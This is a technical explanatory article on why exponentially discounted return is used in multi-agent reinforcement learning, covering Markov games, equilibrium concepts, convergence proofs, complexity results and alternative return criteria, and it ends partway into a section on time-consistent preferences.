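# Exponentially Discounted Return in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Why It Is Used and What the Alternatives Are

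## Rewards, returns and games with several learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. This cycle repeats, possibly forever. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots sharing a warehouse floor or programs bidding in the same auction, learn in the same surroundings at once, and each receives its own rewards.

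To compare streams of rewards, we have to choose a rule that turns each stream into a single number, called the return. The rule determines, for example, whether a reward of 5 now is better than 6 a hundred steps from now, and how to compare two streams that both add up to infinity. The learning algorithm then searches for behaviour with the highest expected return. The most popular rule is exponential discounting, which multiplies each reward by the same constant once for every step of delay.

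### The discounted return

Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) for the constant, a number between 0 and 1 that goes by the name of discount factor. The exponentially discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting is older than reinforcement learning. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) cite Paul Samuelson's 1937 work for time preference in economics. Lloyd Shapley discounted future payoffs in his games of 1953. In control, the study of how to steer a system over time, Dewanto and Gallagher credit Richard Bellman (1957) with the discounted sum, while Ronald Howard (1960) examined the average reward per step instead.

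An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Under a stationary policy, these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the time or on past events. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in that state and follows that policy. Value is defined as an expectation because both the policy and the environment may be random. The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

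Everything after the first reward is itself a discounted return that arrives one step late. So G = r₀ + γG′, where G′ is the return counted from the next step, and values obey the same relation on average. For small problems that is enough to work them out by hand. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a corridor of three cells. The agent tries to move right; each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it was. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1, after which nothing more happens, and γ is 0.9. From the middle cell the value V must satisfy

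V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V,

which gives V = 0.976. From the left-hand cell the agent has to reach the middle first, and the same calculation gives 0.857. An agent that keeps trying collects the reward of 1 sooner or later from either cell, so without discounting both values would be exactly 1. The whole gap between 0.976 and 0.857 is the price of delay.

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead an agent looks. If the reward is 1 at every step, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, an increase of less than one per cent, therefore makes the horizon ten times longer.

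The effective horizon is a rough scale for how far ahead the agent looks, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100 steps, a reward loses half its weight in about 69 steps and still has 37 per cent of it at 100 steps. The steps after the hundredth also carry 37 per cent of the total weight, and a large enough reward there can still change what the agent does.

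Some authors multiply the sum by (1−γ), which turns the return into a weighted average of the rewards. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) does this so that rewards between 0 and 1 yield values between 0 and 1. For a fixed γ, the scaling does not affect which policy is best, but it matters when comparing values across papers. If γ is 0.9, an unscaled value of 40 becomes 4 after scaling.

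### Markov games

With several agents the standard model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Shapley introduced it, and Michael Littman later made it the framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning, as Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues recount in *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A discounted Markov game consists of

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
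- a set of states that all the agents share;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action (the list of what every agent just did);
- a reward function for each agent, which also depends on the state and the joint action;
- a discount factor γ.

All the agents choose their actions simultaneously at each step. The model reduces to a Markov decision process if there is only one agent, and to a repeated game, in which the agents play the same game over and over, if there is only one state. The agents' rewards may be identical, as in a team, exactly opposed, as in chess, or anything in between. Games with no restriction on the rewards are usually called "general-sum".

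A joint policy π is a list of policies, one per agent. The value of state s to agent i under π is

Vᵢ(s) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γrᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

where aₜ is the joint action at step t. The formula looks like the single-agent one with a subscript added. The difference is that the joint action appears inside it, and agent i controls only its own part of that action. The other agents affect its value in two ways: their actions help to determine the reward it gets now, and they help to determine the state in which everybody will be acting next.

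The prisoner's dilemma has a single state, so a partner's behavior affects only current rewards, but that effect is already large. If both agents cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Garrido-Merchán computes that an agent that cooperates half the time averages 1.375 per round against a partner who cooperates a quarter of the time. The same policy averages 4 against a partner who always cooperates and 0.5 against one who always defects. If the game repeats forever with γ = 0.9, the three expected discounted returns are 13.75, 40 and 5. A policy's value in a game is therefore defined only against particular partners. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) conclude in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that some notion of equilibrium must therefore replace optimality, the goal in the single-agent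 problem.

### Best responses and equilibria

If every agent except agent i follows a fixed stationary policy, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Averaging over the other agents' actions in each state gives a definite expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of agent i's actions. An optimal policy for this process is called a best response, because it earns agent i the highest value it can get against those particular policies. Any single-agent method for solving Markov decision processes can find one.

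When all the agents learn at the same time, each one's rewards and transition probabilities change as the others update their policies, so the usual guarantees for single-agent learning no longer hold. Garrido-Merchán treats this as a failure of the modelling assumption that better engineering of the same algorithm will not correct.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. Other games have several equilibria. In the "battle of the sexes", two agents want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football. Going to the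 opera together gives them rewards of 2 and 1, going to football together gives 1 and 2, and going separately gives both 0. Both joint outings are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent randomises in favour of its own preference, and they miss each other five times in nine and earn 2/3 each on average. Reporting that two learners reached a Nash equilibrium of this game therefore doesn't specify whether a given agent earned 2, 1 or an average of 2/3.

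*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) notes that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. This equilibrium holds from every starting state, but it may be hard to find.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker notion than a Nash equilibrium and often fits learning better. In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently, whereas a coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over play that a shared random signal could generate. No agent gains by committing in advance to a policy of its own while the others stay with the distribution. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but a game can have many others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a signal picks one of the three moves uniformly at random and both players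 make it. Every round is a draw, so both earn 0. A player who commits to always playing rock would meet each move equally often and still earn 0 on average. The same is true of any other commitment, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A player who saw the signal "rock" and switched to paper would win, but the equilibrium is called "coarse" because its definition does not rule out gains from deviating after seeing the signal.

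Coarse correlated equilibrium is useful despite being so loose because simple learners can reach it. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. When agents play a one-shot game repeatedly and each one's average regret shrinks to zero, the distribution of their joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. No such result holds for Nash equilibria outside special classes of game. Even convergence to coarse correlated equilibria is harder to guarantee in Markov games, because an agent that deviates visits different states, and how often it visits each one depends on the other agents' changing policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues identify this as a central obstacle to extending the one-shot argument to Markov games. Their definition of the equilibrium lets the deviating agent use any policy, including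 one that remembers the entire history.

All of these definitions depend on whether an agent "gains", and the gain is a difference in expected return. What counts as an equilibrium therefore depends on how the return is computed.

### Four returns on one stream

Exponential discounting has three main alternatives. The finite-horizon return adds up only the first H rewards, where H is fixed. The average reward is the long-run reward per step, defined as the limit of the mean of the first T rewards as T grows. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where k is a positive constant, so the weights fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

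The simplest test is a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The table shows the return of that stream under each rule, alongside the returns of two streams that each contain a single reward.

| Return | 1 at every step, forever | 12 at once, then nothing | 20 after a delay of 15 steps, nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 12 | 4.1 |
| Finite horizon, H = 10 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
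| Average reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 | infinite | 12 | 1.25 |

On the constant stream, exponential discounting at 0.9 and a ten-step horizon both give a return of 10, which is what "an effective horizon of ten steps" means. The two returns can differ on other streams, because a discounting agent gives some weight to a reward 15 steps away, while an agent that stops counting after ten steps ignores it.

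The total in the bottom row is infinite because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, though so slowly that it takes 12,367 steps to pass 10. Changing k changes how fast the sum grows, but the total is still infinite. This is a practical problem because a stream of 2 per step also has an infinite total, so an agent that compares totals cannot tell that it is better than a stream of 1 per step. Exponential discounting gives the two streams values of 10 and 20, and the average gives them 1 and 2. Dewanto and Gallagher mention hyperbolic weights only in a footnote and set them aside because they lack the convenient mathematical properties of exponential ones.

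Suppose an agent must choose between the first two streams. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, or with a ten-step horizon, it takes the 12 over the steady income. Under the average, it takes the steady income, because a single payment of any size adds nothing to the average over an endless run. Hyperbolic discounting also favours the steady income. The rewards are the same in every case, but the choice depends on both the rule and its parameter. Exponential discounting switches to the steady income once γ exceeds 11/12, about 0.917, and the finite horizon switches once H reaches 13.

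A designer who has specified every reward in a Markov game must therefore still choose a return, which defines what the agents are trying to maximise. Dewanto and Gallagher make this point for a single agent, where the choice of criterion alters the optimal policy and almost every part of the method for finding it. With several agents, if a different return changes one agent's best response, it also changes the conditions in which all the others are learning, so their best responses may change too.

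## How discounting makes values finite and computable

The usual first argument for exponential discounting is mathematical convenience. For one agent, the argument is strong, and each step has a short proof. With several agents, values stay finite, but how much of the rest of the argument still holds depends on how the agents' rewards relate to one another.

If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the discounted return is at most R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ) in absolute value, however long the interaction lasts. This bound holds for each agent, regardless of how many agents there are or what the others do. It covers most of the games in the literature, because a model with finitely many states and actions normally has a largest reward. It fails only when rewards can grow without limit. For example, rewards that double at every step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) give an infinite return unless γ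 is below 1/2.

### One agent: an update that converges

Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In words, the best value is the best available combination of a reward now and a discounted value one step later. There is one such equation per state, and each refers to the others.

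Value iteration solves these equations by repetition. It starts with a table of guesses, one per state. Each pass through all the states, called a sweep, puts the current table into the right-hand side of the equations to get a new table.

The sweeps converge because the update is a contraction. Suppose the largest difference between any two tables V and W in any state is d. For a given state and action, the reward is the same under both tables, so the two brackets differ only by γ times an average of the differences V(s′) − W(s′). That average is at most d in size, so the brackets differ by at most γd. If each number in one list is within γd of its counterpart in another, the two maxima are also within γd of each other. So after one sweep the tables differ by at most γd.

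Two different tables therefore cannot both satisfy the Bellman equation, because a sweep would leave both unchanged yet bring them closer together. Each sweep also multiplies the distance from any guess to V* by at most γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the initial guess is zero for every state, the initial error is at most 1/(1−γ), and the error after n sweeps is at most γⁿ/(1−γ).

| γ | Largest possible value | Sweeps for an error of 0.01 | Sweeps for an error of 0.1% of the largest value |
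|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 6,905 |

The computation required therefore grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. The numbers in the third column grow somewhat faster because an error limit of 0.01 is stricter when the values are larger.

These counts are for the worst case, which occurs when a problem has a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. After n sweeps, the table holds 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly γⁿ/(1−γ) below the true value. Other problems converge much faster. In the three-cell corridor of the previous section, also with γ = 0.9, five sweeps bring both values within 0.01 of their true values, because the agent usually finishes after two or three moves.

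Once V* is known, a policy that chooses an action attaining the maximum in the Bellman equation in each state is optimal. This policy is stationary, and no policy that also uses the history or the current time can beat it. Suppose an agent follows some other policy for n steps and then receives V* of the state it has reached. It can't do better than the maximum at any step, so its total is at most V*(s). Replacing that final V* with the rewards the agent actually earns after step n changes the return by at most a fixed multiple of γⁿ. This difference goes to zero as n grows, so the other policy's return can't exceed V*(s) either. Without discounting, this last part of the argument doesn't apply, and in some games no stationary policy is good enough.

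A problem with 20 states and two actions has infinitely many policies that depend on the past, but only about a million deterministic stationary policies. Value iteration doesn't have to check those one by one.

A learning agent usually does not know r and P, so it works from experience instead. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After seeing a reward r and a next state s′, Q-learning makes the update

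Q(s, a) ← (1−α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. With a table of Q-values, the estimates converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The same contraction drives the convergence, while the shrinking steps average out the noise in individual samples. Sampling does slow things down. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts the geometric convergence of methods that know the model with the slower, sublinear guarantees of methods that learn from samples.

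### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Convenience is a reason to like an objective, but it does not show that the objective is the right one. For some interactions there is a better justification. Suppose that after each step the interaction continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good, independently of everything else. The agent adds up its rewards with no discounting at all. It collects the reward at step t only if the interaction has survived t chances to stop, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total is therefore

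E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …,

which is exactly the expected discounted return. Under this reading γ is a continuation probability, and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is the average number of steps before the end. If two firms have a 1 per cent chance of ending their dealings after each round, then γ is 0.99 and they trade for 100 rounds on average.

Shapley's 1953 paper used this form. In his games, play stopped after each step with a positive probability that could depend on the state and the players' latest actions, and payoffs accumulated without discounting. If the stopping probability is 1−γ everywhere, the game is equivalent to one with discount factor γ. If it varies, the largest continuation probability replaces γ in the contraction proof. Later papers often state Shapley's model with a discount factor from the start. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie,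 2025) is one example.

The two readings agree only on expected returns, so the difference between them would matter to a risk-averse agent. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is always exactly 10. Under random stopping, the total averages 10 but has a standard deviation of about 9.5, and roughly one run in ten ends after a single step.

The justification also requires the stopping probability to be constant and known. An agent that is unsure of the probability should not discount exponentially, and this uncertainty is one way to derive hyperbolic discounting. Many multi-agent tasks have no constant stopping probability. A football match lasts for a fixed time, and a warehouse may run for years with no steady chance of closing after each robot's move. In such tasks, γ needs a different justification.

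### Two agents with opposed rewards

The convergence argument carries over almost unchanged to two agents in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. A single table V is enough, holding the values to agent 1. For each state s, the table defines a matrix with one row per action a of agent 1 and one column per action b of agent 2:

M(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

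The matrix describes a one-shot game whose payoffs already include the discounted value of future play. Its value, val(M), is the most that agent 1 can guarantee on average by randomising over rows, whichever column agent 2 picks. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, agent 2 can hold agent 1 to the same number. All equilibria of the matrix therefore have the same value, which linear programming can compute efficiently. Shapley's update replaces the maximum in the single-agent update with val(M).

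The contraction proof needs only one new step. Suppose two matrices M and N differ by at most γd in every entry. If agent 1 plays its best strategy for M in the game N, it still guarantees at least val(M) − γd, so val(N) is at least that high. Swapping the matrices gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two values differ by at most γd. The sweep counts in the table above still apply, but each state now requires solving a linear program instead of finding the largest number. Each agent can also use the final table of values to get a stationary optimal strategy, by solving the matrix game for the current state and playing its optimal strategy for that game.

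As an example, suppose two agents each choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, agent 2 pays agent 1 a reward of 1 and they play again. If both choose tails, agent 2 pays 1 and the game ends. If they differ, nobody pays and the game ends. With γ = 0.9, the matrix has 1 + 0.9V and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its value is (1 + 0.9V)/(2 + 0.9V). Starting from V = 0, the sweeps give 0.5, 0.592, 0.605 and 0.607, the last of which is correct to three decimals. In a single round each agent would choose heads half the time, but here each chooses it only 39 per cent of the time, because a match on heads makes agent 2 play another round as well as pay.

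The exact value in this example involves the square root of 4.81, so it is irrational even though every number in the game is rational. This is one reason computing exact solutions is a separate problem from finding good approximations. Hansen and Nie noted in October 2025 that the precise complexity of computing exactly optimal stationary strategies in zero-sum stochastic games was still open.

Littman's minimax-Q (1994) turns Shapley's update into a learning rule, in the same way that Q-learning does for value iteration. The agent keeps a value Q(s, a, b) for each pair of actions. After each step it updates

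Q(s, a, b) ← (1−α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ val Q(s′) ],

where val Q(s′) is the value of the matrix of Q-values at the next state:

val Q(s′) = max over x of min over b′ of Σ x(a′) Q(s′, a′, b′).

Here x is a probability distribution over agent 1's actions, and the sum runs over those actions. The agent has to observe its opponent's action b, since b appears in the table, but it needs no model of how the opponent chooses.

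*On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) recounts the proofs that minimax-Q converges, but also notes that it can be too pessimistic against a weak opponent. In the heads-or-tails game, the minimax strategy earns 0.607 against an opponent that always plays tails, while always answering with tails would earn 1.

A team whose agents have identical rewards and choose their joint action together is in effect one agent, so the ordinary update with a maximum over joint actions converges. Agents that choose separately still have to coordinate when several joint actions are equally good.

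### Why the update fails for general rewards

When agents' rewards are neither opposed nor identical, a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies still exists, as Fink and Takahashi proved separately in 1964. Deng and colleagues give a proof that shows the role of discounting. They start from any joint policy and calculate, for each agent, state and action, how much the agent would gain by always taking that action in that state while everything else stays the same. They then add each positive gain to the action's probability and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. At an equilibrium there are no gains, so this procedure leaves the joint policy unchanged, and any joint policy it leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a joint policy exists if the procedure is continuous.

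Discounting supplies the continuity by limiting how much an agent's value can change when policies change slightly. The limit that Deng and colleagues derive is proportional to 1/(1−γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a hundred times looser. Continuity is a much weaker property than contraction, however. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique or that repeating the procedure will lead to it.

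The natural way to try to recover an algorithm is to adapt Shapley's, keeping one table of values per agent. For each state, the algorithm builds the one-shot game (the "stage game"), finds a Nash equilibrium, and records what each agent earns there. But a stage game can have several equilibria with different values, so the update has no definite result without a rule for choosing between them. In the battle of the sexes from the previous section, one joint outing gives the agents rewards of 2 and 1, and the other gives 1 and 2.

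Adding a rule for choosing among equilibria does not restore the contraction. Suppose the agents choose the equilibrium with the highest total, the opera leads to state O and football to state F, and γ is 0.9. If both agents' tables give O a value of 0.01 and F a value of 0, they choose the opera, and the first agent's updated value is 2.009. If the tables instead give O a value of 0 and F a value of 0.01, they choose football, and the first agent's updated value is 1.009. The tables differed by 0.01 before the update and differ by 1 after it, so the update made the difference a hundred times larger, whereas a contraction must shrink every difference.

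Games can pose other obstacles besides multiple equilibria. Hansen and Nie describe an example by Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Littman in which two agents take turns and each controls one state with two actions. The only stationary equilibrium is random. In a game of this kind with γ = 0.75, agent 1 acts in state 1 and agent 2 acts in state 2. "Keep" leaves the game in the same state, and "send" moves it to the other one.

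| State and action | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, send | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, keep | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, send | 0 | 0 |

If both agents always keep, agent 1 earns 4 from state 1. It could earn 9 by sending, because agent 2 would then keep the game in state 2, where agent 1 receives 3 per step. Once agent 1 always sends, agent 2 does better by sending too, since each return to state 1 soon brings it another 3. But if both always send, agent 1 earns nothing, so it goes back to keeping. Agent 2 then prefers to keep as well, and both agents are back to always keeping.

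The only stationary equilibrium has agent 1 sending with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12. Both agents are then indifferent between their two actions, so an agent's own action values don't determine how often it should take each one. The correct frequency is the one that makes the *other* agent indifferent. Away from the exact equilibrium values, the agent to move strictly prefers one action, so value iteration that always picks the better action cycles forever. Deng and colleagues attribute to Zinkevich and his co-authors the general conclusion that value-iteration methods cannot find stationary equilibria in general-sum games.

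Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman published in 2003, is the learning version of the stage-game update. Each agent estimates Q-values for itself and for all the others, so it has to see their rewards as well as their actions. It then replaces the maximum in Q-learning with its own payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the estimated stage game. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, note that the convergence proof relies on restrictive assumptions. In essence, every stage game that comes up during learning must have an equilibrium of one of two types. Either it gives all the agents their highest possible payoff, or each agent would benefit if somebody else deviated from it. Equilibria of the same type all have the same values, which removes the jumps. The battle of the sexes has neither type. Because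 the estimates keep changing, it is hard to know in advance whether the condition will hold throughout learning.

### How hard it is to find a stationary equilibrium

Work in complexity theory suggests that no algorithm, from this family or any other, will be fast on every game. The relevant class of problems is PPAD. Each problem in PPAD is a search problem that must have a solution because a path through an enormous graph has to end somewhere, but following the path may take exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem.

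Part of the hardness comes from one-shot games. A Markov game with a single state and γ = 0 is a one-shot game, and computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player one-shot game is already PPAD-hard. Deng and colleagues showed that computing approximate stationary equilibria of discounted games is also in PPAD, so adding states and future rewards does not move the problem into a harder class. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) also prove membership in PPAD in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*.

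The more surprising results are about turn-based games, in which only one agent acts in each state. Such a game is trivial if it has a single state, because the agent that acts there picks its favourite action. Jin and colleagues found that with many states and many players, computing a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard even at a constant discount factor. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proves the same for two players at γ = 1/2, where the effective horizon is only two steps. By contrast, a single agent with that discount factor needs eight sweeps to get within 0.01 of its optimal values.

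Stationary coarse correlated equilibria are also hard to compute, even though linear programming finds them easily in one-shot games. In turn-based games, only one agent acts at a time, so a shared signal has no simultaneous actions to coordinate. A coarse correlated equilibrium in these games therefore amounts to a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find.

Hansen and Nie later simplified the hardness proof for two players and made it more precise. Their construction turns a logical circuit into a game. Each node of the circuit becomes a state, and the probability that the state's controller picks action 1 represents the node's value. A probability below about 0.05 counts as "false", one above about 0.93 as "true", and anything between as undetermined. To build a NOT gate from node u to node v, they give v's controller two options. Action 0 leads to u, where v's controller earns more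 the likelier u's controller is to pick action 1. Action 1 leads to a fixed reward. If u is true, going to u is worth more, so v's controller picks action 0 and v is false. If u is false, the fixed reward is worth more, so v's controller picks action 1 and v is true. Other gates work similarly, and an equilibrium of the game solves the whole circuit. Because the circuit can contain loops, the nodes can't simply be solved one after another.

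Heavy discounting helps this construction because, at γ = 1/2, rewards beyond the next state can add at most 1/12 to an agent's value, which is too little to disturb the gates. A small discount factor shortens the horizon, but the best action in each state still depends on the policies in neighbouring states, which in turn depend on the policies in other states.

Hansen and Nie prove PPAD-hardness for any accuracy finer than about 0.0006, with rewards between 0 and 1 and returns scaled to the same range. They also prove that the exact two-player turn-based problem is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. Any such game described by rational numbers has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. But they construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

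These theorems concern the worst case, and the games in the proofs are artificial. A tolerance of 0.0006 is also tighter than many applications need. Jin and colleagues identify an easy class of turn-based games, in which each player is rewarded at only one state, which it controls, and always with the same sign. These games have an equilibrium without randomisation, and polynomial-time algorithms find it. Still, the theorems rule out a general guarantee like the one for a single agent, unless every problem in PPAD is solvable in polynomial time.

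### Cutting off the horizon

Part of this hardness comes from requiring a *stationary* equilibrium, and discounting makes it possible to drop that requirement. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those after step L add at most γᴸ/(1−γ) to any agent's return. So the agents can treat the game as if it ended after L steps and play arbitrarily after that, with little loss of accuracy. Working backwards from the last step then quickly finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of the shortened game, or a Nash equilibrium if the agents take turns. The resulting policies depend on the step number as well as the state. For one agent, the contraction guaranteed a stationary optimal policy, but in these two cases requiring stationarity makes the computation hard. Nash equilibria of games with simultaneous moves stay PPAD-hard to compute even without that requirement, because a single step can already contain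 a hard one-shot game.

When agents also have to learn the game, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* provides a method that finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of this time-dependent kind. The number of runs it needs grows with the largest number of actions any one agent has, not with the number of joint actions, which multiplies with every extra agent. The bound on the number of runs rises steeply as agents become more patient, because it contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)¹⁰. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that factor by ten billion. The agents also need a shared source of random numbers.

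Yorulmaz and colleagues remove that last requirement. Their agents do not communicate, share random numbers or see one another's policies, and each updates its own policy from its own feedback. For a target error ε, they cut the game off after

L = log( 2/((1−γ)ε) ) / log(1/γ)

steps, rounded up. The part they discard is then worth at most ε/2, which leaves the other half of the error for learning. With ε = 0.01, the cut comes after 73 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 986 steps at 0.99. These numbers are close to the sweep counts for a single agent because they come from the same geometric sum.

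In the shortened game, each agent runs a form of mirror descent, a method that moves probability towards actions that have recently done well while keeping the policy close to the previous one. Agents use lower learning rates for the early steps of the game than for the later ones, so their behaviour at the early steps changes more slowly. This addresses the obstacle from the previous section, that an agent cannot tell how often a different policy would visit each state while the other agents keep changing theirs. Slow changes at the early steps keep those frequencies nearly steady at the later steps.

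The number of learning episodes that guarantees an error of ε is about

(2C/ε) to the power L + 1/3,

where C depends on the number of agents, their actions and the horizon. For a game with a long fixed horizon this would be exponential in the horizon. For a fixed γ, however, L grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the whole expression is "quasi-polynomial": it grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε but much more slowly than an exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues believe this to be the first guarantee of its kind for independent learners in discounted games with no restriction on the rewards.

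The bound is useless as a practical guarantee. C is larger than 1, but even with C = 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take more than 10¹⁶⁸ episodes at γ = 0.9 and more than 10²¹ at γ = 0.5. The method does far better on small examples. In four test games, including a chain of battles of the sexes and a routing game, the possible gain from deviating fell over 1,000 episodes. In those runs, every agent received the exact value of each of its actions after every episode. If agents see only their own states, actions and rewards, the guarantee also requires that a little random exploration by every agent reach every state with at least some fixed probability.

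A lower bound in the same paper suggests that a much better general guarantee may not exist. It concerns coarse correlated equilibria that mix a moderate number of joint policies, with the agents randomising independently within each one. Independent learners produce this kind of mixture. If the basic PPAD problem takes exponential time, then for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an accurate equilibrium of this kind, even on a central computer that knows the whole game. The bound does not apply to the earlier polynomial-time method, which uses shared random numbers to correlate the agents' actions within a single policy.

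Discounting does not prevent this because the hard games are short. For a one-shot game with n actions per player, the proof builds a Markov game whose length is proportional to log n. Over so few steps, a fixed discount factor shrinks the rewards by at most a polynomial factor in n, so a sufficiently accurate algorithm would still have to solve the hard part. The upper and lower bounds do not quite match, and Yorulmaz and colleagues leave the exact complexity open.

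### Agents that avoid risk and make mistakes

Changing the agents' objectives can also restore convergence. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, assume that agents are risk-averse and boundedly rational. A risk-averse agent prepares for an opponent policy that is somewhat worse for it than the one it expects, and a penalty limits how far the two policies can differ. A boundedly rational agent chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. Both features smooth the agent's response.

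With enough smoothing, each stage game has exactly one equilibrium, and a small change in the payoffs moves that equilibrium only a little. This removes the sudden switch between opera and football. Zhang and Mazumdar then use the unique equilibrium in place of the maximum in the Bellman update and prove that the result is a contraction, provided that γ stays below

α / ( α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂) ).

Here A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions the two agents have, α measures the strength of the smoothing, and L now measures how steeply the risk penalty can rise as the imagined policy moves away from the expected one.

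According to the abstract, the algorithm converges in all infinite-horizon general-sum Markov games, but the theorem covers only two-player games with discount factors below this limit. The theorem requires the penalty to curve upwards by at least α everywhere and never rise faster than L, which is possible only if α is at most √2 times L. With two actions per agent, the limit is therefore at most 0.2, an effective horizon of 1.25 steps, and more actions lower it further. The theorem doesn't cover discount factors of 0.9 and above, which give agents a horizon of ten steps or more. Even when the theorem applies, the algorithm converges to an equilibrium between cautious, error-prone agents, which is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

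## Consistent preferences over time

Another argument for exponential discounting is that it makes an agent's plans time-consistent, whatever algorithm computes them. This means that a plan the agent judges best now will still be best when the later steps arrive. No other weighting that depends only on delay has this property. The proof is short, but a designer can reasonably reject some of its premises. It also doesn't show whether the other agents in a game have any reason to believe the plan.

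### What consistency requires

Suppose an agent at step k gives weight w(k, t) to a reward that arrives at step t. Exponential discounting sets this weight to γ^(t−k), but other rules are possible. The weights at each step determine a best policy for every situation that may come up later. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call the weights time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the policies that are best at different steps choose the same actions in every situation still ahead.

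An agent can change course after a surprise without violating this definition, because the best policy already specifies how to respond to surprises. In games, an agent that acts differently because its partners have changed their behaviour is responding to new information, and its preferences may still be consistent.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that weights are time-consistent exactly when, for every step k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

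w(k, t) = αₖ w(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

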